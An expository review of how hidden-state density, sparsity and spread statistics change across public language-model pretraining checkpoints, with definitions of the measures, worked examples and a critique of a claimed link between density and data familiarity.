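# How the Statistics of Hidden States Change During Language-Model Pretraining, and Which Changes Come Before Fine-Tuning

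## Hidden states, checkpoints and the question

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities through several layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every piece of text in the input. These vectors are the model's hidden states. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers summarise the vectors with statistics, such as how evenly the activation in one vector is spread over its coordinates, or how many directions the vectors for a set of inputs occupy together.

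Such statistics change as a model trains, but what the changes mean is unclear. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to give familiar inputs *dense* hidden states, while those for unfamiliar inputs stay *sparse*. In a dense state, activation is spread over many coordinates; in a sparse one, a few coordinates carry most of it. Testing this proposal requires knowing how a transformer, the standard design for language models, turns a prompt into a prediction, and what its developers save during training.

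### One prompt through a transformer

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The keys to the cabinet". Before Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights (adjustable numbers) from the research group EleutherAI, can process this prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own row in a table of learned numbers. That row is the token's starting vector, which has 2,048 coordinates in Pythia-1B.

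Sixteen layers then revise the vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms each position's vector by itself. Attention is how the vector at "cabinet" can come to carry the fact that the subject, "keys", is plural. Neither block replaces the vector; both add to it. With $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, Jin and colleagues' version of the update amounts to

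$$h_{\text{mid}} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h_t^{(\ell)}), \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h_{\text{mid}}).$$

(This leaves out the normalisation steps inside each layer. Pythia also departs from it slightly: Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, ran the two blocks side by side on the same incoming vector, not one after the other.)

The *last hidden state* is the vector that the final layer outputs at the last token, here "cabinet". Jin and colleagues take most of their measurements on this vector because the pattern they describe is clearest there.

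A final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The readout matrix, which has one row $w_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$ (50,304 rows in Pythia-1B), then gives each token a score, called its logit. The logit is the dot product $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$ of the token's row with the normalised hidden state $h$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{\ell_v} / \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$. A competent model should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

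After 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B does not. He and colleagues found that its hidden state at that point favours "is" under the readout of the moment. They then kept the same hidden state and swapped in the readout from the end of training, and "are" came out ahead. The hidden state already held something useful that the readout could not yet turn into the right answer. In general, if training turns $h$ into $h'$ and $w_v$ into $w'_v$, the logit changes by

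$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v),$$

so a logit can move because the hidden state changed, because the readout changed, or because both did. A model's answers are therefore a poor guide to when its hidden states changed.

A measure of evenness over coordinates can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Doubling the gain on one coordinate (and any bias the normalisation adds to it) and halving the matching column of the readout leaves every logit unchanged, but it doubles that coordinate of the normalised hidden state. He and colleagues note this symmetry for the readout, and it applies to the normalised hidden state as well. A density figure can thus depend on whether the researcher takes the vector before or after the final normalisation. Jin and colleagues define the last hidden state as the final layer's output, while He and colleagues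 take it after normalisation.

### Pretraining and what follows it

A new model starts with random weights. Pretraining adjusts them to raise the probability the model gives to each next token in a very large body of text. Each adjustment is computed over a batch of text and is called a step. Biderman and colleagues used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens a step, and trained each Pythia model on roughly 300 billion tokens. Pretraining sets no target for the hidden states, so if they become denser or sparser, that is a by-product of learning to predict text.

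Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is all the training that follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a common sequence, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) uses for its open models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on prompts with example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

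The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is not sharp. Olmo 3's base training has a main stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and a final stage on long documents. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for fine-tuning. For a sister model, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* gives the proportions as 14% question answering, 8% "thinking" and 6% instructions. Because such base models have already been trained on some of the material used in fine-tuning, the end of the main stage is a better place to look for patterns that precede fine-tuning. But even ordinary pretraining data can contain instruction examples. The pretraining corpus Dolma 1.7 includes a collection of them called FLAN, and *Tracing LLM Bias across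 Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the removal of FLAN and other sources.

### Three possible sources of a pattern

Suppose a researcher finds that a finished chat model has sparser hidden states for some inputs than for others. The difference might come from the architecture, since attention and normalisation transform the vectors even when the weights are random, or it might come from pretraining or fine-tuning. The researcher cannot tell which by examining only the finished model, because all three have shaped its hidden states.

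Checkpoints can show whether a difference in a hidden-state statistic comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step of training, and a researcher can load each one, feed it the same inputs and compute the same statistic. At step 0 the model has learned nothing, so any difference between inputs comes from the architecture, the random weights and the inputs. He et al. use step 0 as a baseline. They train a linear classifier on the untrained model's hidden states to see what it can already decode, and attribute only the improvement over that to training. A difference that is missing at step 0 but present in a base checkpoint comes from pretraining, while one that first appears in the tuned checkpoints comes from fine-tuning. Mixed cases are likely, where pretraining creates a small difference and fine-tuning increases it, so the size of the difference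 at each checkpoint also matters.

Yahia and colleagues measured social bias in a model's preferences, not a hidden-state statistic, but they covered the full training sequence. They tested 92 checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, from early pretraining through midtraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. The bias score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, under 7% of pretraining, and overall stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all the later stages. Someone who tested only the finished model might well have attributed the bias to fine-tuning.

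The comparison has some awkward practical details:

- The "before" model has to be the true parent of the "after" model. When Yahia and colleagues compared internal mechanisms across fine-tuning, they used OLMo 2's last midtraining checkpoint, because Ai2 had fine-tuned that one and not the released base model.
- Some parents are unavailable. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model from Alibaba, has no released base version.
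- The inputs have to be equally fair to both models. Jin and colleagues wrap their mathematics problems in a chat template, the special markers that set off a user's message. A base model may have seen few such markers, in which case the wrapping is itself unfamiliar.

Studying an untrained model also cannot rule out every effect of the architecture. Some design feature might matter only once the weights have grown, and testing for that requires comparing trained models with different architectures.

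### The public checkpoint series

Most developers publish only final weights. The series below are the most useful exceptions.

| Series | Sizes | Pretraining checkpoints | Tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | None |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 1B: every 1,000 steps in an extra early run to about step 36,000; 7B: from step 150 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
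| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 7B: step 0, then from step 1,000 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 8B: from 210 billion tokens to 15 trillion | Yes; stage by stage in version 1.5 |
| LMEnt | 170M to 1B | Every 1,000 steps, 110 per pass through the data | None |

Pythia remains the best model suite for studying the start of training. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, each once on the full corpus and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, and saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models. Models that share a version of the corpus trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct the exact contents of any batch. Pythia's weakness is its age, since its models trained on 300 billion tokens, a small fraction of what was used for Olmo 3 or Apertus.

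Even Pythia's spacing can be too coarse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a brief period in which models do worse than chance at working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the released 160M model, performance is lowest at step 2,000, but the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the true minimum could be well before or after that. teys7007 therefore provides a new run, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, with a checkpoint every 50 steps through the transition. Performance in that run is lowest at step 2,850.

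OLMo 2 has published checkpoints from pretraining through to the tuned model. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 of them for one 16-layer model in the series. However, the main 1B run has only six checkpoints before step 30,000, so Yahia and colleagues also used the extra early run, which started from the same initial weights.

Apertus, from a Swiss project led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, was trained on far more text than the Pythia models. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) studied how the grammar of a text relates to the local geometry of its hidden states, using seven Apertus checkpoints up to 15 trillion tokens. The first checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, about 70% of the text that a Pythia model sees in total. The relation was already present by then, so these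 checkpoints can be used to test whether it lasts but not to find when it began. Domenichelli and colleagues decline to name a common starting point for the two series.

*LMEnt* is the most direct resource for studying familiarity. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person, place or other entity that their tools could find in English Wikipedia, about 400 million mentions, and then trained 12 models on the text. The annotations distinguish "Buffalo" the city from "Buffalo" the football team, and they include mentions where the text says only "the team". An index links each entity to the training steps at which it appeared, so a researcher can look up how many times an entity had appeared in training before a given checkpoint. Most studies have to estimate this from word counts. The models are small, and their training data is limited to 3.6 billion tokens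 of Wikipedia, seen between one and six times.

Step counts are not directly comparable across model series, because the number of tokens per step varies. A thousand steps is about 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia and about 33 million in LMEnt. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sensibly puts several families on one scale by comparing them at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens, but intervals that long can miss early changes. He and colleagues place the main reorganisation of Pythia's readout between steps 512 and 1,600, or about 1 to 3.4 billion tokens, which is too short a span for 20-billion-token intervals to capture.

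Newer releases widen the range of models more than they add early checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists a step-0 checkpoint for Olmo 3, but He and colleagues found none between that and step 1,000. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 (2026) released in March, replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism in three quarters of its layers and otherwise stays close to Olmo 3. It therefore offers a rare test of whether a pattern depends on attention, though an imperfect one because the learning-rate schedule also differs. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models that continue from the finished Apertus 1.0 base models and add images and audio, so their training starts much too late to show anything emerging. The most recent suite, *SwaFlow* (2026), offers 386 saved training states of flow language models. These models do not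 learn by ordinary next-token prediction, so their results would need separate interpretation.

### The claim and its three questions

Jin and colleagues write that "representational density is a learned property of data familiarity". They report that the pattern appears in models pretrained only to predict the next token, without task-specific fine-tuning, and conclude that it is a fundamental property of language models. Their evidence comes from finished models, small transformers trained on invented facts, and a simplified mathematical model. It does not cover the pretraining of full-sized models on real text, which can be studied with public checkpoints.

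The claim combines three questions that can have different answers. $S_t(x)$ denotes the sparsity of the last hidden state that the checkpoint at step $t$ produces for input $x$.

1. *Does the statistic move during pretraining?* This asks only whether the average of $S_t(x)$ over a fixed set of inputs changes with $t$.
2. *Does it come to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?* Here the quantity of interest is the gap $D_t$, the average of $S_t$ over unfamiliar inputs minus its average over familiar ones. The claim predicts that $D_t$ becomes positive and grows beyond $D_0$, its value in the untrained model.
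3. *Does this hold across models and recipes?* The gap should then have the same sign for other random seeds, sizes, architectures and training data.

Training can change the average density of hidden states without changing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, it could make every hidden state denser by the same amount. The gap can also open while the average hardly moves, which may happen if hidden states become denser for familiar inputs and sparser for unfamiliar ones.

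The second question also depends on what counts as familiar. Jin and colleagues vary difficulty in finished models by using harder problems, more answer options or longer contexts, and they explain the results by familiarity. But difficulty and familiarity can vary separately, since a long sum in everyday words is hard but not unfamiliar, and a rare surname can appear in a very easy sentence. A fair comparison would match familiar and unfamiliar inputs on length, wording and difficulty, so that they differ only in their history in the training data.

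Two more public collections help with the third question. PolyPythias repeats Pythia training from different random seeds, and DataDecide varies the pretraining data while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. Yahia and colleagues used ten seeds of the 410M Pythia model and 25 DataDecide models, and their results show that a single run can be misleading. Across the ten seeds, the overall score on one bias benchmark had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points, but the score for one of its categories, bias about physical appearance, differed by as much as 19.44 points.

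## How density and spread are measured

Density describes one hidden state, while spread describes how many directions the hidden states of many inputs occupy together. The term "effective rank" can refer to either. Jin and colleagues use it for a property of one vector, while Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use it for a property of a set of vectors. The claim that familiar inputs get denser hidden states concerns single vectors, so a result about spread does not directly support or refute it.

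### Measures of one hidden state

Jin and colleagues' main measure is Top-k energy. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ coordinates, let $\mathcal{T}_k$ be the largest $k$ percent of them in absolute value. Then

$$\text{Top-}k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^d h_i^2}.$$

Top-5% energy is the share of a hidden state's squared length that comes from the largest 5% of its coordinates, which is 102 of 2,048 in Pythia-1B. A higher share means a sparser vector.

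Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the absolute values, $\|h\|_1$, with the ordinary length, $\|h\|_2$:

$$\text{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|h\|_1/\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

It is 0 when all coordinates have the same size and 1 when only one of them is non-zero.

Per-vector effective rank treats the squared coordinates as a probability distribution, $p_i = h_i^2 / \sum_j h_j^2$, and takes its entropy:

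$$\text{EffRank}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^d p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The exponential of an entropy can be read as the number of coordinates that would give the same entropy if they shared the energy equally. Dividing this number by $d$ gives a fraction that is higher for denser vectors.

Jin and colleagues also use the mean absolute value, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i |h_i|$, and treat a lower value as a sign of a sparser vector. Of these measures, only the mean absolute value changes when the whole vector is multiplied by a constant.

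The table shows how the measures behave on two vectors with four coordinates each. It gives Top-25% energy because 25% of four coordinates is one.

| Measure | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-25% energy | 25% | 75% |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0 | 0.27 |
| Per-vector effective rank | 1 | 0.58 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1.5 |

For the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), the squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the largest coordinate holds 9/12 of the energy. The absolute values sum to 6 and the length is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$, which gives a Hoyer sparsity of $(2 - 1.73)/(2 - 1) = 0.27$. The entropy of the four energy shares is 0.837, and $e^{0.837} \approx 2.31$, so the energy is as concentrated as if 2.31 coordinates shared it equally. Dividing 2.31 by the number of coordinates gives 0.58.

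The mean absolute value ranks this pair in the wrong order. Jin and colleagues interpret a higher mean as a sign of a denser vector, but (3, 1, 1, 1) has a higher mean than (1, 1, 1, 1) only because it is longer. Scaling it to the same length lowers its mean to 0.87, below the other vector's mean of 1. At a fixed length, the mean absolute value carries the same information as Hoyer sparsity; when length varies, it reflects both length and sparsity. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only for comparisons within one model, layer and token position, where lengths should be similar. Two checkpoints of the same model may not meet this condition, since training can change the length of the hidden states. Jin and colleagues' mathematical model also uses the mean absolute value, so a proof that it rises or falls does not by itself show how Top-k energy changes.

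The scale-free measures can also disagree, because each is sensitive to different details. Top-k energy ignores how energy is distributed within the top group and among the remaining coordinates. The vector $(3, \sqrt{3}, 0, 0)$ has the same Top-25% energy as $(3, 1, 1, 1)$, but its Hoyer sparsity is 0.63 and its effective rank is 0.44. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests common measures against six desirable properties. Of these measures, only the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality and which Jin and colleagues also define, has all six. Hoyer sparsity has five, but its value changes when a vector is joined to a copy of itself. For $(3, 1, 1, 1)$ it drops from 0.27 to 0.21. This hardly matters within one model, where the number of coordinates is fixed, and the effect is tiny with thousands of coordinates.

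Top-k energy and effective rank both depend only on the squared coordinates, so one limits the other, and published figures can be checked for consistency. For one set of prompts, Jin and colleagues report that the top 5% of coordinates in the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B hold 57% of the energy, the top 10% hold 67%, and the effective rank is 0.67. Under their own formula, a vector with those shares can have an effective rank of at most 0.32, and even an average over very unequal vectors could not exceed about 0.46. Their effective-rank column must come from another formula or contain an error, so its values should not be compared with effective ranks from elsewhere.

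### What random numbers score

A vector of random numbers has an effective rank of 0.48, so this value does not mean that about half the coordinates are unused. The figures in this part were calculated for this report from the formulas above and are not published results.

Suppose that the coordinates are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0, and that $d$ is large. Scale does not affect Top-k energy, Hoyer sparsity or effective rank, so the variance can be set to 1. The largest 5% of coordinates are then those beyond $q = 1.96$ in absolute value. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the share of energy beyond $q$ is

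$$k + 2q\,\varphi(q) = 0.05 + 2(1.960)(0.0584) \approx 0.279.$$

For the top 10%, $q = 1.645$ and the share is $0.10 + 2(1.645)(0.1031) \approx 0.439$.

The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, so $\|h\|_1/\|h\|_2 \approx 0.798\sqrt{d}$ and Hoyer sparsity approaches $1 - 0.798 \approx 0.20$ as $d$ grows (it is 0.207 at 2,048 coordinates). For the effective rank, the entropy is approximately $\ln d - \mathbb{E}[z^2 \ln z^2]$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The expectation equals $2 - \gamma - \ln 2 \approx 0.730$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. Exponentiating the entropy and dividing by $d$ gives $e^{-0.730} \approx 0.482$.

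Other distributions give quite different scores. A uniform distribution has no tails, while a Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

| Coordinates | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy | Effective rank | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 5% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform around 0 | 14.3% | 27.1% | 0.649 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian | 27.9% | 43.9% | 0.482 | 0.20 |
| Laplace | 42.4% | 59.5% | 0.316 | 0.29 |

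The percentage for a single Gaussian vector of 2,048 coordinates typically differs from 27.9% by a little under one percentage point, and the average over a thousand such vectors hardly differs at all.

Any claim about density needs this baseline, because a dense vector is not necessarily an informative one. A random vector carries no information about the input, but it is far denser than the Qwen hidden states above. If Top-5% energy falls towards the random value of 28% during training, the model may be spreading useful information over more coordinates. The coordinates may also only be becoming more Gaussian, as sums of many small, independent contributions tend to do, and Top-5% energy would be the same in either case. This ambiguity applies to Jin and colleagues' small models trained on invented facts, whose Top-5% energy of 26% to 31% is within about three points of the random value.

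The plain Gaussian is also a lenient baseline for real models, because some of their coordinates are typically larger than others whatever the input. A Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, estimated from the model, would be stricter. If a hidden state is sparser than the plain baseline but matches the stricter one, its extra sparsity reflects a fixed feature of the model's coordinates rather than the particular input.

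### Measures of many inputs

To measure spread, a researcher runs $M$ inputs through the model, subtracts the average hidden state from each hidden state, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $F$. The covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}F^\top F$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction. If the hidden states vary only along one line, only one eigenvalue is above zero. If they vary equally in every direction, all the eigenvalues are equal.

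RankMe turns the eigenvalues into a number of directions. In Li and colleagues' version,

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^d p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

RankMe uses the same entropy formula as per-vector effective rank, but with eigenvalues in place of squared coordinates and without dividing by $d$. For a cloud with variances of 9 and 1 along two directions, the proportions are 0.9 and 0.1, and RankMe is 1.38.

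The name comes from *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the measure to judge image models without labelled data. *RankMe* uses the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. For the same cloud, the singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the result becomes 1.75. *RankMe* also does not subtract the average, so a large component that all inputs share counts as a direction. RankMe figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

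The decay exponent, often written alpha-ReQ, measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall when sorted from largest to smallest. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, observed that the sorted eigenvalues in image models often follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it steeper. A large $\alpha$ means a few directions hold most of the variance. With four directions, $\alpha = 1$ gives eigenvalues in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and a RankMe of 3.46, while $\alpha = 2$ gives 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 and a RankMe of 2.43.

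Measured eigenvalues do not form a perfect line, so the estimate depends on which ones the researcher fits. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) leaves out the first nine eigenvalues and the last 10%. Garrido and colleagues note that the power law fails when the representations have collapsed onto a few directions. RankMe does not assume that the eigenvalues follow any particular shape, so it is the safer of the two for checkpoints where hidden states may have collapsed.

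Both statistics weight a direction by its variance, which can differ from its usefulness. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about chance, when they kept only the ten directions with the most variance. It was 85% when they removed those ten and kept the rest. So the model did not need the directions with the largest eigenvalues for this task, even though those eigenvalues influence RankMe the most.

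Intrinsic dimension uses distances instead of variances. If points fill a $D$-dimensional region evenly, the number within a radius $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^D$. The more dimensions there are, the more the neighbours crowd towards the outer edge of a given radius. With $T_1 \le \dots \le T_k$ for the distances from a hidden state to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

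$$\hat{D} = \Big[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\Big]^{-1}.$$

If four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as they would along a line, the estimate is 1.27. If they lie at distances 1, $\sqrt{2}$, $\sqrt{3}$ and 2, as they would on a flat surface, every logarithm halves and the estimate doubles to 2.53. Four neighbours are too few for an accurate estimate, but the doubling is correct because a surface has two dimensions and a line has one.

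Intrinsic dimension and RankMe can differ greatly, because a curve is locally one-dimensional but can extend in many directions. Let $t$ vary uniformly from 0 to $2\pi$, and let the hidden state be $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots)$, up to $\cos 50t$ and $\sin 50t$. The points lie on a single closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. The 100 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so RankMe is 100.

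Absolute estimates of intrinsic dimension are not very reliable. Domenichelli and colleagues tested three estimators on an artificial Gaussian cloud with a true dimension of 100, and the maximum-likelihood estimate was far too low. Arputharaj and colleagues note that an estimator based on the two nearest neighbours also underestimates dimensions above about 20. For their main results, Domenichelli and colleagues used an estimator based on the angles between neighbours. They sensibly repeated the analysis with the other two and looked for patterns that all three share.

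Models with more spread-out representations also don't always perform better. Garrido and colleagues found that good performance required high rank, but high rank did not guarantee it. They advise comparing RankMe only between runs of the same training method. Arputharaj and colleagues compared such statistics with the accuracy of 260 image models and found that intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy most reliably, but how reliable each statistic was depended on the architecture and the training objective.

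### Dense vectors with no spread, sparse vectors with full spread

Density and spread can vary independently. The table shows four sets of hidden states with four coordinates each. RankMe is computed here without subtracting the average, because subtracting it from identical vectors would leave only zeros, for which the formula is undefined.

| Hidden states in the set | Per-vector effective rank | RankMe |
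|---|---|---|
| Every input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Every input gives (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| A quarter of the inputs each give (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 4 |
| A quarter of the inputs each give (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 4 |

A model that gave the same dense vector for every input would look ideal by any density measure and would be useless, since the readout could not tell one input from another. A model that gave each input a single active coordinate, with all coordinates in equal use, would have the sparsest possible hidden states and still span every direction. (Subtracting the average would lower its RankMe from 4 to 3, or in general from $d$ to $d - 1$.)

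The last two sets in the table differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Rotating all the hidden states together preserves every distance and every eigenvalue, so RankMe, alpha-ReQ and intrinsic dimension stay the same. Density can change from one extreme to the other, because it depends on where the axes lie. If the rows of the readout rotate along with the normalised hidden state, every dot product $h \cdot w_v$ and every prediction also stay the same. Density therefore depends on a model's coordinates as well as on what the model has learned. It can still be meaningful, since training may well favour particular axes, but interpreting a density result requires some reason to think the axes matter.

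Stretching one coordinate, unlike rotating the whole space, affects measures of both density and spread. A coordinate that is very large but equal for all inputs affects only density. For example, adding one coordinate 50 times the typical size to a Gaussian vector of 2,048 coordinates raises its Top-5% energy from 28% to about 68%, but has no effect on the covariance, which is computed after subtracting the average. Real models have such coordinates, known as massive activations.

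### Comparing checkpoints

A comparison of two checkpoints should use the same texts, cut at the same place, so that any difference comes from the weights. Li and colleagues ran 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, through every checkpoint and took the last token of each. Domenichelli and colleagues also took the last token, but they cut their excerpts at the end of a sentence, within a limit of 100 tokens, so most of their measurements are of the hidden state at a punctuation mark. Length also matters, because in the early layers of all three models they studied, the number of tokens in an excerpt was the best single predictor of its intrinsic dimension.

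The layer has to stay fixed because a result can reverse between layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between the difficulty of a mathematics problem and Top-10% energy was 0.27 at the final layer and −0.09 at layer 8. Spread seems to depend less on the layer, since Li and colleagues saw the same sequence of changes over training in the intermediate layers as in the last one.

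Researchers should also state whether they measure hidden states before or after the final normalisation, which neither Jin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues do explicitly. The effect depends on the type of normalisation. OLMo 2 uses RMSNorm, which rescales the whole vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The rescaling cannot change Top-k energy, but it does affect RankMe, because it brings long and short hidden states to a similar length before the researcher computes the covariance. The gains can change Top-k energy: a gain of 0.5 on the first coordinate of (3, 1, 1, 1), with the others left at 1, lowers its Top-25% energy from 75% to 43%. Pythia's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias, so it can change density even when all the gains are equal. Because the gains change during training, a trend measured after normalisation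 may partly be a trend in the gains, and measuring at both points would show whether it is.

Spread measures need many inputs because $M$ inputs can occupy at most $M$ directions, and RankMe underestimates spread even when $M$ is somewhat larger than $d$. A cloud that varies equally in 2,048 directions would have a RankMe of about 1,240 if measured on 2,048 inputs and about 1,910 on 15,000, according to a standard approximation from random-matrix theory. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 samples. Li and colleagues recomputed their curves with different numbers of inputs and found the same rises and falls. Estimating intrinsic dimension requires a large set of reference points for the same reason. When Domenichelli and colleagues enlarged theirs from 12,000 to 15,000, the median estimate changed by 2.5% with 1,000 neighbours and by 0.03% with 50.

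Density can be measured on a single input, since each hidden state has its own value. But Jin and colleagues describe the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs as noisy for individual examples and clear only in averages over a dataset, so the average difference should be reported with an estimate of its sampling error.

Finally, the series should include step 0, to give the starting gap $D_0$. The untrained model's hidden states may not match the Gaussian baseline, and familiar and unfamiliar inputs may already differ at this step. This could happen, for example, if the two kinds of input tend to end on different tokens, since each token has its own random starting vector.

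## Density and familiarity in finished models

Jin and colleagues compared easier and harder prompts in finished models from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. They made prompts harder in four main ways, and each time the last hidden states became sparser on average. But harder prompts differ from easier ones in more than familiarity, so familiarity may not explain the change. The models had also probably all been instruction-tuned, so the results cannot show when the pattern arose.

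### Four ways to make a prompt harder

MATH-500 contains 500 problems at five levels of difficulty, from basic arithmetic to advanced competition mathematics. Jin and colleagues ran them through Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, Top-10% energy rose and the mean absolute value fell as difficulty increased.

For multiple-choice questions, they started from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 14 academic fields and has ten answer options per question. They added five or ten wrong options by altering the existing ones, for example by flipping a sign or changing a unit. In Qwen2.5-3B, all five measures shifted toward greater sparsity as the number of options rose from 10 to 15 to 20, in nearly every field. Four other models showed the same overall pattern.

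The third manipulation pairs a question with a passage that is either true or false. One false passage defines a "random variable", rather than a variable, as a named container for a value in a computer program. Another describes an equation as showing that nine expressions are equal, rather than two. In Qwen2.5-3B, false passages raised Top-5% energy by 1.1 percentage points, Top-10% energy by 1.0 points and Hoyer sparsity by 0.038. The p-values are below $2 \times 10^{-29}$, which rule out chance but do not show that the effect is large. The direction was the same in models with up to 70 billion weights.

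Finally, the LongReason benchmark keeps a question fixed and varies the length of the background text before it, here from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 1B, the intermediate layers hardly changed with length, while the final layers became sparser. (One sentence in the paper has sparsity falling as the text gets longer, but this is evidently a slip, since the figure captions and the rest of the argument have it rising.)

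The largest difference comes from a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which Jin and colleagues put different text before simple questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?"

| Text before the question | Example | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | On the inside, bananas are white. | 57.2% |
| Unrelated fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 58.2% |
| False statement | On the inside, bananas are green. | 59.8% |
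| Random word | Promotion | 76.0% |

Replacing a true statement about bananas with a false one added 2.6 points. Replacing it with a single random word added almost 19.

### Averages by level and single problems

For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Jin and colleagues report correlations of −0.915 between accuracy and Top-10% energy and 0.897 between accuracy and the mean absolute value. Each correlation is based on only five data points, one for each difficulty level, so the 95% confidence interval for the first is wide, from about −0.99 to −0.17.

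They also correlated sparsity with difficulty across individual problems in DeepMath-103K, which has about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty scores. These correlations are much weaker. If harder problems give sparser hidden states, the values in the energy columns below should be positive and those in the last column negative.

| Hidden state | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy | Mean absolute value |
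|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, final layer | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, final layer | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.027 |

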